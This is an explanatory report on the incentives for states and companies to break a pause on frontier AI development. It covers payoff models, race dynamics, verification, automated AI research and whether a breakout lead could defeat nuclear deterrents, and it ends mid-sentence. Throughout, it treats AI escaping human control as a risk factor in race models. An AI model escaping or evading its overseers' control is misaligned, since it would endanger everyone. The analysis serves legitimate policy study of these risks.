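# Why States and Companies Might Break a Hold on Frontier AI Capability

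## What is a capability hold, and what counts as breaking it?

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time. A handful of companies, most of them in the United States and China, train these systems on large clusters of specialised chips, and each tries to make its next system more capable than the last. A capability hold is a commitment by one or more parties to pause that advance while other work goes on. That work is mainly safety research, particularly alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend.

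A hold is meant to give developers time to make each new generation of AI systems safe. Carlsmith argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that without enough time they will fail, and that with powerful enough systems the failure could kill or disempower everyone. Carlsmith works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in his own name. He thinks a large coalition of states could keep dangerous systems from appearing for at least a few years, but he doubts that a hold could last for decades, because too many actors could build AI unsafely, a change of political leadership could take a party out of the coalition, and research on algorithms is hard to police. A party that holds keeps its chips, researchers and trained models, so it can start again whenever it chooses. Breakout means resuming capability development, secretly or openly, while the other parties still hold.

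### What the parties promise to stop

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of a pause between two countries, gives a simple definition of a hold. In the model, a developer divides its compute (its chips, data centres and electricity) among serving customers, capability research and safety research, in shares *i*, *x* and *s*, where *i* + *x* + *s* = 1. A hold sets *x* to zero and lets the other two uses continue. Breakout means raising *x* above zero while the rival's *x* stays at zero. All three uses run on the same chips, so a party needs no new equipment to break out.

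Inspectors cannot measure *x* directly, so a working agreement has to name something they can check. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model. This draft treaty was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that thinks current methods will probably end in disaster. It would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, and leave smaller ones unrestricted. Developers had already passed the proposed limit: DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The treaty would let people keep using existing models.

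A limit of this kind loosens over time because researchers keep finding ways to get more from the same computation. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen. At that pace, after a little over two years, a run at the legal maximum would perform as well as a run ten times as large at the start of the hold. Carlsmith notes that progress would probably slow during a hold, since fewer people would work on it and they would have less compute for experiments. To address the problem, Scher and colleagues propose banning research that advances towards superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability at all cognitive tasks) as well as large training runs. Without a research ban, a party could follow every rule on training and still end the hold with much more capable AI than it had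 at the start.

### Why some proposals place the hold at a high level

Scher and colleagues want to halt development before any AI system can automate AI research. They fear that after that point, AI systems would improve their successors so fast that substantially superhuman AI might follow within months or a few years. Other proposals would halt development later. The best known is "Plan A" in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, in which the United States and China pause AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and resume it in 2040.

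The argument for stopping later is that AI systems would do much of the safety work. Carlsmith observes that human alignment researchers are few and slow, and he treats room for automated alignment research as the key goal of any restraint. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* describes a worrying alternative, in which vast numbers of AI workers advance capability, or at least could, while safety research is still limited by human labour. A hold at the level where AI speeds up alignment research would direct AI labour to safety instead of capability.

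But this labour is easy to reassign to capability research. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* reports an argument by Greenblatt and Stastny that an AI good at alignment research must also be good at AI research and development generally. Carlsmith, in a comment under *Can we safely automate alignment research*, thought it very possible that capability research is inherently easier to automate than alignment research. Alignment involves more questions for which nobody has a reliable test of success, whereas a capability experiment usually produces a score.

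Gan's model assumes that, for the same compute, research at the top-expert level runs ten times as fast as research at the level where AI first automates machine learning engineering. No one has measured this figure. If it is anywhere near right, a high hold allows much more safety research per month than a low one, but a party that cheats also gains much more. A high hold also makes it harder to tell honest use from dishonest use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists classifying chip activity among the core difficulties of verification when the inspected party wants to deceive, and a data centre full of AI researchers working on alignment would look much like one full of AI researchers working on something else.

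### Who makes the promise

One party can hold alone. Carlsmith distinguishes "burning a lead", in which a front-runner slows down only while it stays ahead, from "dropping out of the race", in which a developer stops even though rivals will pass it. A lead may not last long. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

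In a conditional hold, a party promises to hold only as long as its rivals do. In a mutual hold, two or more parties commit jointly, usually with some way to check compliance. A company that resumes development because a competitor raced ahead has broken an unconditional promise but not a conditional one, provided the competitor really did race ahead. That can be disputed when the evidence is secret.

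It also matters whether companies or states are holding. When the companies are all in one country, its government can pass a law, inspect premises and punish offenders, and Carlsmith is comparatively hopeful about holds of this kind. States have no such authority above them, so their treaties depend on inspection, the threat of retaliation and each government's view of its own interest. Scher and Thiergart therefore design for a harder opponent, a well-resourced state that tries to defeat the inspectors. A government that restrains its own companies while a foreign rival continues is in effect holding unilaterally on the nation's behalf.

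### Four ways a hold ends

If the parties agree that the safety work is done and go ahead together, nobody has broken the hold. Otherwise, it can end in one of four ways.

In a secret breach, a party resumes work and conceals it. Carlsmith's example is a state-backed algorithmic project that runs on whatever chips have escaped foreign monitoring.

Open withdrawal is a party's public announcement that it no longer considers itself bound. The Soviet Union withdrew this way from the nuclear test moratorium that had begun in 1958, declaring in 1961 that it would resume testing.

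A hold with an end date expires if the parties fail to agree on an extension, even if no one has decided to resume. New START, the last treaty to cap American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 with no successor.

Redefinition leaves a promise in place but changes what it requires. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate.

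Only some of these count as breakout. A secret breach always does. Open withdrawal counts for as long as the others keep holding, which may be only days. Expiry releases everyone on the same date, so a party gains an edge only if it has prepared better than its rivals. Redefinition is the hardest to judge. A company that rewrites its own policy may be within its rights and may publish every change, but competitors who relied on the old wording now face a rival that has resumed work or is free to. The same can happen under a treaty if, for example, a party reclassifies a capability project as safety research.

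### Payoffs and equilibria

Game theory offers a compact way to describe the temptation. Suppose two parties each choose to hold or to advance. Four outcomes are possible for each of them, and four letters stand for what each outcome is worth:

- T, the breakout payoff: it advances while the other holds.
- C, the cooperation payoff: both hold.
- R, the race payoff: both advance.
- S, the exposure payoff: it holds while the other advances.

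(Textbooks often write R for the "reward" of cooperating and P for the "punishment" of mutual defection, so the letters need care when moving between sources.)

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, defines a Nash equilibrium as a state in which no player can do better by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. An equilibrium can be bad for every player.

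In a prisoner's dilemma, T > C > R > S. The table uses T = 5, C = 3, R = 1 and S = 0, and each cell gives A's payoff first.

| | B holds | B advances |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A advances** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds, A gets 5 by advancing and 3 by holding. If B advances, A gets 1 by advancing and 0 by holding. A does better by advancing in both cases, and so does B. Mutual advance is therefore the only equilibrium, and each gets 1, although each would get 3 if both held.

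In a trust dilemma, which many writers call a stag hunt, C > T > R > S. Here C = 4, T = 3, R = 1 and S = 0.

| | B holds | B advances |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A advances** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now A prefers to hold if B holds, and to advance if B advances. The game has two equilibria, one in which both hold and one in which both advance. Both parties prefer the first, but they can still end up in the second.

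The two games require different remedies. Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will hold. In the trust dilemma, A's expected payoff is 4*p* from holding and 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, from advancing, so holding is better when *p* exceeds one half. A therefore needs reassurance, meaning evidence good enough to raise its estimate above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, A's expected payoff is 3*p* from holding and 1 + 4*p* from advancing, so advancing is better even if A is certain that B will hold. The remedy is enforcement, meaning a penalty that changes the payoffs. A penalty greater than 2 for advancing alone would reduce A's payoff from 5 to less than the 3 it gets from a mutual hold. If B faces the same penalty, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma, and both parties then need reassurance as well.

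Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, draw the same distinction between commitment devices, which change the payoffs, and verification, which only makes a breach visible. They doubt that any realistic commitment between states could change the payoffs when a state believes its survival is at stake. They think this does not rule out cooperation, because a race to superintelligence is already a trust dilemma, since racing risks war, loss of control and the end of democratic checks on whoever wins. The 2026 essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* reaches a similar view and concludes that, strictly speaking, a treaty needs no enforcement once both sides are sure of each other.

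That conclusion depends on which table describes the parties. Abraham and colleagues show that the same race can fit either table, depending on whether the advantage of being first outweighs the shared risk of haste. Which one applies depends largely on what the parties believe. Carlsmith notes that a government that sees no danger may want to advance whatever its rivals do, and may prefer a race even to a mutual hold. For such a government R is larger than C, and neither reassurance nor a modest penalty would get it to join a hold.

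### Where the temptation comes from

Three things push a party towards breakout, and each acts on a different part of the calculation.

The prize for moving first affects T. Abraham and colleagues list what a first mover might gain: influence over standards, new markets, strategic leverage and military advantage. Katzke and Futerman consider the extreme case, in which the first mover gains a decisive military advantage over every state without superintelligence. If the prize raises T from 3 to 5 in the second table while C stays at 4, the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

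Suspicion changes *p* and can break a hold even if every payoff stays the same. A party that would gladly hold alongside an honest rival will advance if it thinks the rival is more likely than not to be cheating. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes, called breakout "too easy", citing both the incentive to race and the fear that others will act on it.

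Pressure at home lowers C, the value of a mutual hold, because the people who decide whether to hold also bear the burden of holding. Investors want returns, ministries want a stronger military, and an incoming leader may not feel bound by a predecessor's promise. If this pressure reduces C from 4 to 2 in the second table, C falls below T. The party then has a reason to break out even if the prize is no larger than before and its rival has kept every term.

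## Is it in a state's interest to hold while a rival might race?

The payoff tables in the previous section used made-up numbers. Whether a state should hold depends on which side is ahead and by how much, how much the winner gains, and how likely haste is to end in disaster. Several models calculate the payoffs from these quantities. In most of them, each side decides only once, so nobody can punish a defector later.

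### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team can go faster by taking fewer precautions. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum μ. It then picks a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety), and the team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI. That team's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster for everyone. A team scores 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

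The risk depends on what the teams know. For μ = 2, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

The race is more dangerous with more teams and safer with less enmity between them. More surprisingly, knowing more about capabilities can lead teams to take more risks. A team that doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, can't tell whether cutting corners on safety would win it the race. When teams know only their own capability, weak teams take more risks. When they know everyone's, the leader takes risks whenever the runner-up is close. The leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the level of enmity, so at full enmity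 a lead of 0.5 means a 50% chance of disaster.

There are exceptions. If μ is high and teams know only their own capability, adding teams reduces the risk, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats many rivals. When enmity and μ are both low, the race can be safer if teams know each other's capabilities than if they know only their own.

A more recent paper, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they try to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks. The number of competitors is also a concern in this model, because above a critical number of firms, they all race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them.

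One assumption in the 2013 model counts heavily against holding. The model gives both a disaster and defeat by a fully hostile rival the lowest possible score, 0. A state that expects such a rival to win therefore has nothing to lose by risking a disaster.

### When disaster can be worse than defeat

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, drop that assumption. Their paper is a preprint without peer review, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. In the model, two states each choose to pause or to race. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − *W*, and a catastrophe −*C* to both. Four quantities describe their situation:

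- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's head start in computing power, research and wealth. It is 0 when the two are level.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled AI, *C*, measures how bad a catastrophe would be relative to a safe win. It can be greater than 1. (This *C* is a cost. It has nothing to do with the cooperation payoff C in the earlier tables.)
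- Technological uncertainty, σ, blurs the link between effort and victory. When it is near 0, the better-placed state almost always wins.

A state that pauses takes full precautions, while one that races gains speed but accepts a 15% chance that its AI escapes control if it wins. If the two are level and σ is 0.1, a state racing against a paused rival wins 82% of the time. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on expert surveys, whose results vary widely. Median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%, while respondents to an older survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%.

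Racing buys a better chance of gaining *W*, but it also puts a 15% risk on any win. Let *q* be the rival's chance of winning when both states follow the same policy. A state does better to pause alongside a paused rival if

*C* ≥ (*W* / 0.15) × (1 − exp(−0.15/σ)) × *q* − 1

and to pause even against a racing rival if

*C* ≥ (0.85*W* / 0.15) × (exp(0.15/σ) − 1) × *q* − 1.

When the states are level, *q* is one half for both. As the gap widens, *q* falls for the leader and rises for the laggard, so the laggard must fear catastrophe more before it will pause.

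The thresholds produce four outcomes. In the first, both states race, because neither fears catastrophe enough to give up its chance of winning. The prisoner's dilemma falls in this group. In the second, they face a trust dilemma. In the third, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. In the fourth, both pause. With *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, the formulas give the following ranges for the cost *C*:

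| Leader's head start (Δ) | Both race | Trust problem | Leader pauses, laggard races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

Suppose both governments think a catastrophe would be twice as bad as a safe win would be good, so *C* = 2. If neither is ahead, they could agree to hold, provided each trusts the other to do so. If one has a small lead, both race, because the laggard gains too much by racing and the leader is not far enough ahead to ignore the laggard. If the lead is larger, the leader feels safe enough to pause, but the laggard still races.

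A smaller prize makes it easier for states to hold. If *W* falls to 0.7, two evenly matched states can hold together once *C* passes 0.8 instead of 1.6. Doubling σ to 0.2 has almost the same effect on that threshold and also lowers the point at which both pause regardless, from 8.9 to 2.2. In Roussel and colleagues' formulas, one of the two states always wins, so σ measures luck, although they interpret it partly as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible. Great uncertainty also doesn't reliably make real governments wait. Tan points out in *The Suicide Region* that standard investment theory predicts delay under extreme uncertainty, yet the United States and China are speeding up. Tan explains this as a contest to move first.

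The model has a more serious problem when applied to a capability hold, because in it a state that pauses can still win. A paused state wins 18% of the time against an equal that races, and 62% of the time if it has a head start of 0.2. But a party to a capability hold has stopped advancing, so a rival that keeps going will sooner or later pass it. If a paused state could never win, then under the same payoffs racing would always be the better response to a racing rival, however high the cost *C*. The 15% risk would be there either way, and only racing would offer a chance of the prize. Both states could still hold, but only if each trusted the other.

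### What rivals know about each other

A state that trusts its rival's intentions may still want to know how close behind the rival is. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the 2013 model, in which the best performer always won. Its main variable is decisiveness, which is how likely a small lead in performance is to bring victory.

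They find that public knowledge of capabilities is usually safer than private knowledge, except in highly decisive races. States compete less when they learn they are far apart in capability, but cut corners to get ahead when they learn they are close. The second effect is larger in a decisive race because a small gain in speed decides who wins.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with four cases from the Cold War and after. In 1957 the Soviet Union exaggerated its missile production without proving its claims. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets were far ahead, and the United States built quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Argentina and Brazil knew they were far behind the nuclear powers and chose not to race. Sputnik showed everyone that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in space, and the United States rushed to launch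 its own satellite within months. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret, and no rival responded with a race. The cases fit the model, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to illustrate it, and four examples cannot test it. Argentina and Brazil may have had many other reasons for restraint.

This finding is a problem for holds at a high level of capability. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to become more decisive as the goal gets closer, which is when public knowledge does the most harm. Yet a hold at that stage needs inspections, which can reveal how close the parties are. The model cannot show whether such a hold would be a mistake, because its states cannot make agreements. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that where agreements are possible, information can help by letting each side base its behaviour on what the other does.

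### The case for a trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman argue that the usual assumptions behind the case for racing in fact make a race too dangerous to want. Those assumptions are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival.

Their first argument is that a race could lead to war. If superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent, a rival would have reason to attack the leader's data centres before the work was finished. The leader could avoid an attack in only three circumstances. If the rival did not understand what was at stake, there would be no one to race. The project might stay secret, but that is unlikely at the scale required. If the rival expected to win, the race would be too close for either side to have time for safety.

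The second argument is that a decisive advantage probably requires very rapid improvement, because gradual progress would let other states keep up, and rapid improvement makes an AI hardest to control. The third argument is that the few people in charge of an AI this powerful would have the same overwhelming advantage over their own country as over foreign ones.

Katzke and Futerman illustrate the result with payoffs of 10 each if both states hold, 1 each if both race, 2 for a state that races alone and 0 for a state that holds alone. With these payoffs, a state should hold if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold is greater than one in nine. The chance had to be greater than one half in the previous section's trust dilemma, where the reward for cooperation was smaller. The 10 is only an example, and no one has estimated the actual payoff.

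They also show how a frightened state could race anyway. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, it chooses the lower risk and builds, even though this puts all of humanity at risk. If inspections could bring its estimate for China below 10%, it would hold by the same reasoning.

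The argument about war is the strongest of the three because it requires only that each government fear the other's success, not that either believe AI could escape control. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a model of competing firms, supports the general pattern. When the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, firms in the model prefer to stop if and only if their rivals stop.

The case for a hold at the level of top human experts is weaker than the case for a ban on superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that a state might benefit from AGI mainly by spreading it through its economy rather than by building it first. The benefit of being first and the danger would then both be smaller, and it is hard to say which would shrink more.

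### Should the laggard stop first?

One argument, sometimes called "pause from behind", is that the state in second place gains most by stopping. A laggard that cannot win can still influence how carefully the leader proceeds. If the leader can see that the laggard has stopped, it can slow down too without losing its lead. The laggard loses the race either way, but it is more likely to survive the result if it stops. The 2013 model partly supports this, since a leader whose lead everyone can see becomes more careful as that lead grows.

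The argument depends on several conditions. The laggard must have no realistic chance of overtaking the leader, gain little by finishing second, and prefer the leader's victory to a disaster. The leader must be able to check that the laggard has stopped, and to restart in time if the laggard does. It must also believe that a delay would make a real difference to safety. A sudden jump in capability could give the laggard a realistic chance of overtaking, and a short pause might achieve little if alignment is very hard.

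Roussel and colleagues' model gives the opposite result because the laggard in it can win. When the leader's head start is 0.2, the laggard wins 12% of the time if both states pause and 38% if it races while the leader pauses. At that gap, the leader would match a rival's pause even if the cost *C* were zero, but the laggard would do so only if *C* were at least 3.6.

The dispute is mostly about whether racing improves the laggard's chances and how much the laggard hates losing. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that a laggard leaves a risky technology unused until it draws level with the leader, if the two are only moderately hostile or the laggard is fairly weak. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise an earlier version of that work as finding that a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe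 Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some support to the pessimists. It found that falling behind led players to develop unsafely, though players in a simplified game may not behave as governments do.

A laggard that races may also do less harm than it seems. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. When the danger is high enough, there is an equilibrium in which the leader stops at a chosen distance ahead of safety and the follower races to catch up. The follower adds no danger while catching up, because risk in this model depends only on how far the most capable system is ahead of safety. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, however, both sides can run dangerous tests, and the race becomes riskier the more overall safety depends on the eventual loser. Which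 model is more realistic depends on whether a second-place project could cause a catastrophe with systems less capable than the leader's.

### A cost that nobody can measure

These results all depend on how likely and how bad a government thinks a catastrophe would be. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* lets readers enter their own estimates. For illustration, suppose a mutual hold is worth 0, and building alone is worth 1 if the AI stays under control and −*C* if it does not. A state then does better by building unless the chance of losing control is greater than 1/(1 + *C*). If a catastrophe is as bad as building safely is good, that threshold is 50%. It falls to 10% if a catastrophe is nine times as bad, and to 1% if it is ninety-nine times as bad.

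No experiment can tell a government which of these figures to use. The 15% in Roussel and colleagues' model is no firmer. If racing carried a 5% risk instead, two level states with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1 could hold together only once *C* passed 2.9, compared with 1.6 before. (The model also makes racing less of an advantage when it is safer, so the change would be larger if the speed gained stayed the same.)

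Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from a catastrophe is growing. They cite the 2023 open letter for a six-month pause, which more than 30,000 people signed, the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks that November, and the safety institutes that governments founded afterwards. Fudenberg and Koh add that in September 2026 several heads of American AI companies endorsed slowing frontier development, and more than 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to do so. This evidence shows that more people are worried, but not that any government fears a catastrophe more than it values winning the race. Official concern can also be short-lived. Roussel and colleagues count President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety as evidence, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

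Some governments may doubt there is any danger because they cannot picture it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) replies that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real risk. This is a fair reply to someone who treats the unfamiliar as impossible, but it does not provide a value for *C*.

Governments may also differ in how much they care about avoiding disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that democracies care more than autocracies, partly because they take more care to limit casualties in war. In their model, a democracy facing a reckless autocracy responds by lowering its own safety. The link between type of government and attitude to AI risk is an assumption, but a difference in attitude from any cause would have a similar effect.

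Roussel and colleagues give both states the same cost *C*, and say that different beliefs about it would be worth modelling. Their formulas already allow a simple test with two evenly matched states, *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, in which A puts the cost at 5 and B at 1. A would hold if it trusted B to do the same. But B races whatever A does, because its estimate is below 1.6. A then races too, because its own estimate is below 8.9. If A's estimate were 10, A would hold and B would race alone.

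## How large an advantage would the first to break out gain?

The largest gain anyone has proposed from breakout is a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in 2014 as a lead, in technology and other respects, that makes "complete world domination" possible. A country could have the best AI and the largest economy and still lack this advantage if a rival could refuse its demands. A country that had it would have little to fear from later punishment for breaking the hold.

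The argument that a short lead could grow this large has three steps. First, AI takes over AI research, so each improvement speeds up the next. The leader then pulls ahead faster than rivals can copy or steal its work. Finally, the leader turns its lead into military or economic dominance before anyone can stop it.

Even slow progress during a hold would put the first state or company to break out ahead of the others. How much that lead matters depends on whether the others could still catch up once they noticed and resumed development.

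### How strongly does AI speed up AI research?

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings, which cover who leads the work but not how much faster it goes. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, human review of code has already become the bottleneck at the company.

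Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out how strong the feedback would have to be. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stayed fixed. Their condition multiplies three quantities, and progress accelerates by itself if the product is greater than 1:

- The return to research is how much algorithms improve for a given increase in research effort. Cunningham and colleagues put it at about 1, because both have roughly tripled each year.
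- The response of capability to better algorithms is about 6.5 on the scale they use, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.
- The response of research effort to capability is how much more research a company gets done when its AI improves by one point on the index. Almost no direct evidence exists for this number.

The first two figures imply that one extra point must raise research effort by at least 15%, since 1 / 6.5 is about 0.15. As a rough comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, and Anthropic engineers surveyed in 2026 said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, while 15% per point would have required a gain of more than ninefold.

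Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining. They think the engineers' fourfold figure is probably too high, which strengthens the conclusion, but that the gain per point is rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. Anthropic's Mythos Preview model beat human researchers 64% of the time in the company's April 2026 comparison of research decisions, up from 50% for models from 2025.

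A shortage of compute could limit the feedback. About 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on experiments rather than final training runs, and a company with ten times as many ideas may not have the chips to test them. Many algorithmic improvements also help mainly in very large training runs. In an extreme version of the model, better algorithms stop helping once there is too little compute to use them. A secret project on a small stock of hidden chips would reach that limit long before a country that withdrew openly and used all its data centres.

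Progress might also come in spurts. If a piece of software already uses half of what a chip can do, AI can at most double its efficiency. And AI could improve quickly at tasks with a clear test of success, such as coding and mathematics, but slowly at the messier work that armies and economies depend on.

All these estimates describe the AI systems of 2025 and 2026. A hold at the level of top human experts would begin with systems that are much better at research. A party that broke out of that hold might therefore pass the 15% threshold immediately, though nobody has data on systems at that level.

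### Would the lead last?

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that the winner of a race would gain a decisive advantage. If AI improves through a long series of levels, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but probably not one at level 29. If no single level brings dominance, the winner needs a large lead, which rivals can try to prevent in several ways.

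Rivals can copy the leader's work, which usually costs less than making the discoveries themselves. A trailing company can train its model on the answers of the leader's model, a technique called distillation, or a state can steal the leader's model. On a common five-level scale of cybersecurity, where level 5 would stop the most capable states, AI companies generally reach level 2 or 3. Rivals can also sabotage the leader's project or attack its data centres. The leader could also lose control of its AI, and then nobody would have a decisive advantage.

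Recent data support the point about copying. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by about four months. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives scores based on which of two answers people prefer. In March 2026, Anthropic's best model scored 1,503 and the best model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, scored 1,424, which means people would prefer Anthropic's answer about 61% of the time. But the best closed model's lead over the best open one grew from 0.5% in August 2024 to 3.3% in March 2026.

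These figures come from a period when every company was advancing and the leaders sold access to their models. If one party broke out in secret, rivals would have no product to copy, and a party still keeping to the hold would have to break it to train a stronger model with stolen algorithms.

Automation could also make theft harder. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that once AI systems do the research, few or no people will know the important secrets, so spies will have nobody to recruit. On this view, a head start of years would definitely be enough, and one of months might be. This assumes that the leader can stop its AI systems from leaking and that nobody attacks or isolates the leader first.

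A short delay could also leave a rival further behind than it does now. If research ran ten times as fast, the rate used in Gan's model for the top-expert level, a rival four months behind would be behind by 40 months of research at the old pace. So although the four-month lag is good evidence that leads are short today, it is weak evidence of how large a lead a breakout from a high hold would give.

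### Could AI defeat a nuclear deterrent?

Even a large lead in AI might not bring military dominance over a nuclear power. Nuclear states hide some of their weapons in submarines and keep others on mobile launchers, so that enough would survive a surprise attack to strike back. An attacker would have to find nearly all of these weapons at the same moment, destroy them before they fired, and shoot down any missiles that were still launched.

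Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think AI could make the search much easier by analysing intelligence, and that autonomous weapons could attack the command systems leaders use to order a launch. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* also raises the fear that AI could design a missile defence that stops every missile.

The attacker would need to be extremely reliable. Suppose a country has 100 hidden launchers, and each attack succeeds or fails independently:

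| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

A weakness shared by all the launchers would change this calculation. For example, an intrusion into the command network might disable the whole force at once. But the attacker could not rehearse such an attack on the real target, and it could lose several cities if it made a single mistake.

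*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reports the political scientist James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could defeat such methods and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. This depends on defenders adapting in time. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that America formally began building the first of its new Columbia-class submarines in 2020 and should finish it in 2031, and that even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade. If AI sped up weapons research, the defences could fall far behind.

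Attackers face delays too, because they would have to build sensors, drones and interceptors in large numbers, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that robotics has advanced comparatively slowly. Some defences, such as decoys and new patrol routes, take much less time to introduce than a new submarine takes to build. A breakout of a few months therefore seems unlikely to disarm a major nuclear power, unless AI finds a weakness that needs little new hardware to exploit.

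*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another version of Tan's paper, contains a formula for when a nuclear first strike would pay. Let π be the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, *D* the damage from retaliation if it fails, and *I* the cost of the attack. The strike pays only if the prize is worth more than

(*I* + (1 − π) × *D*) / π.

If *I* is 1 and *D* is 100, the prize must be worth more than 910 when the chance of success is 10%, but only about 12 when it is 90%. Tan argues that nothing similar restrains a race to AGI, because the winner would dominate the loser in every domain and the loser could not strike back. But this assumes that AI has already defeated the loser's nuclear forces. If those forces survive, the loser can still deter the winner, and second place is worth more than the zero Tan assigns it.

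To reflect their doubts about the advantage, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff for breaking out (T) from 4 to 3, the same as the payoff for mutual cooperation (C). Each side gets 1 if both race (R), and a side that holds while its rival races gets 0 (S). They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But with these numbers, racing does as well as holding if the rival holds and better if the rival races, so a party with any doubt about its rival would still race. They intend the numbers only as a ranking, and they point to further benefits from cooperation. A hold would be stable only with those benefits, or if the payoff for breaking out were lower than they assume.

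### Dominance through economic growth

A country might gain a decisive advantage without attacking anyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a self-described speculative essay, considers whether the country leading in AI could grow until every other economy was tiny by comparison. This possibility is the best reply to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, because it requires neither a sudden jump in capability nor a way to destroy submarines.

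Today's economies grow roughly exponentially, so two countries with the same growth rate stay in the same proportion. If AI and robots could do all the work, output could pay for more AI and more robots, which would produce still more output, and growth might keep speeding up. Forethought illustrates this with the formula

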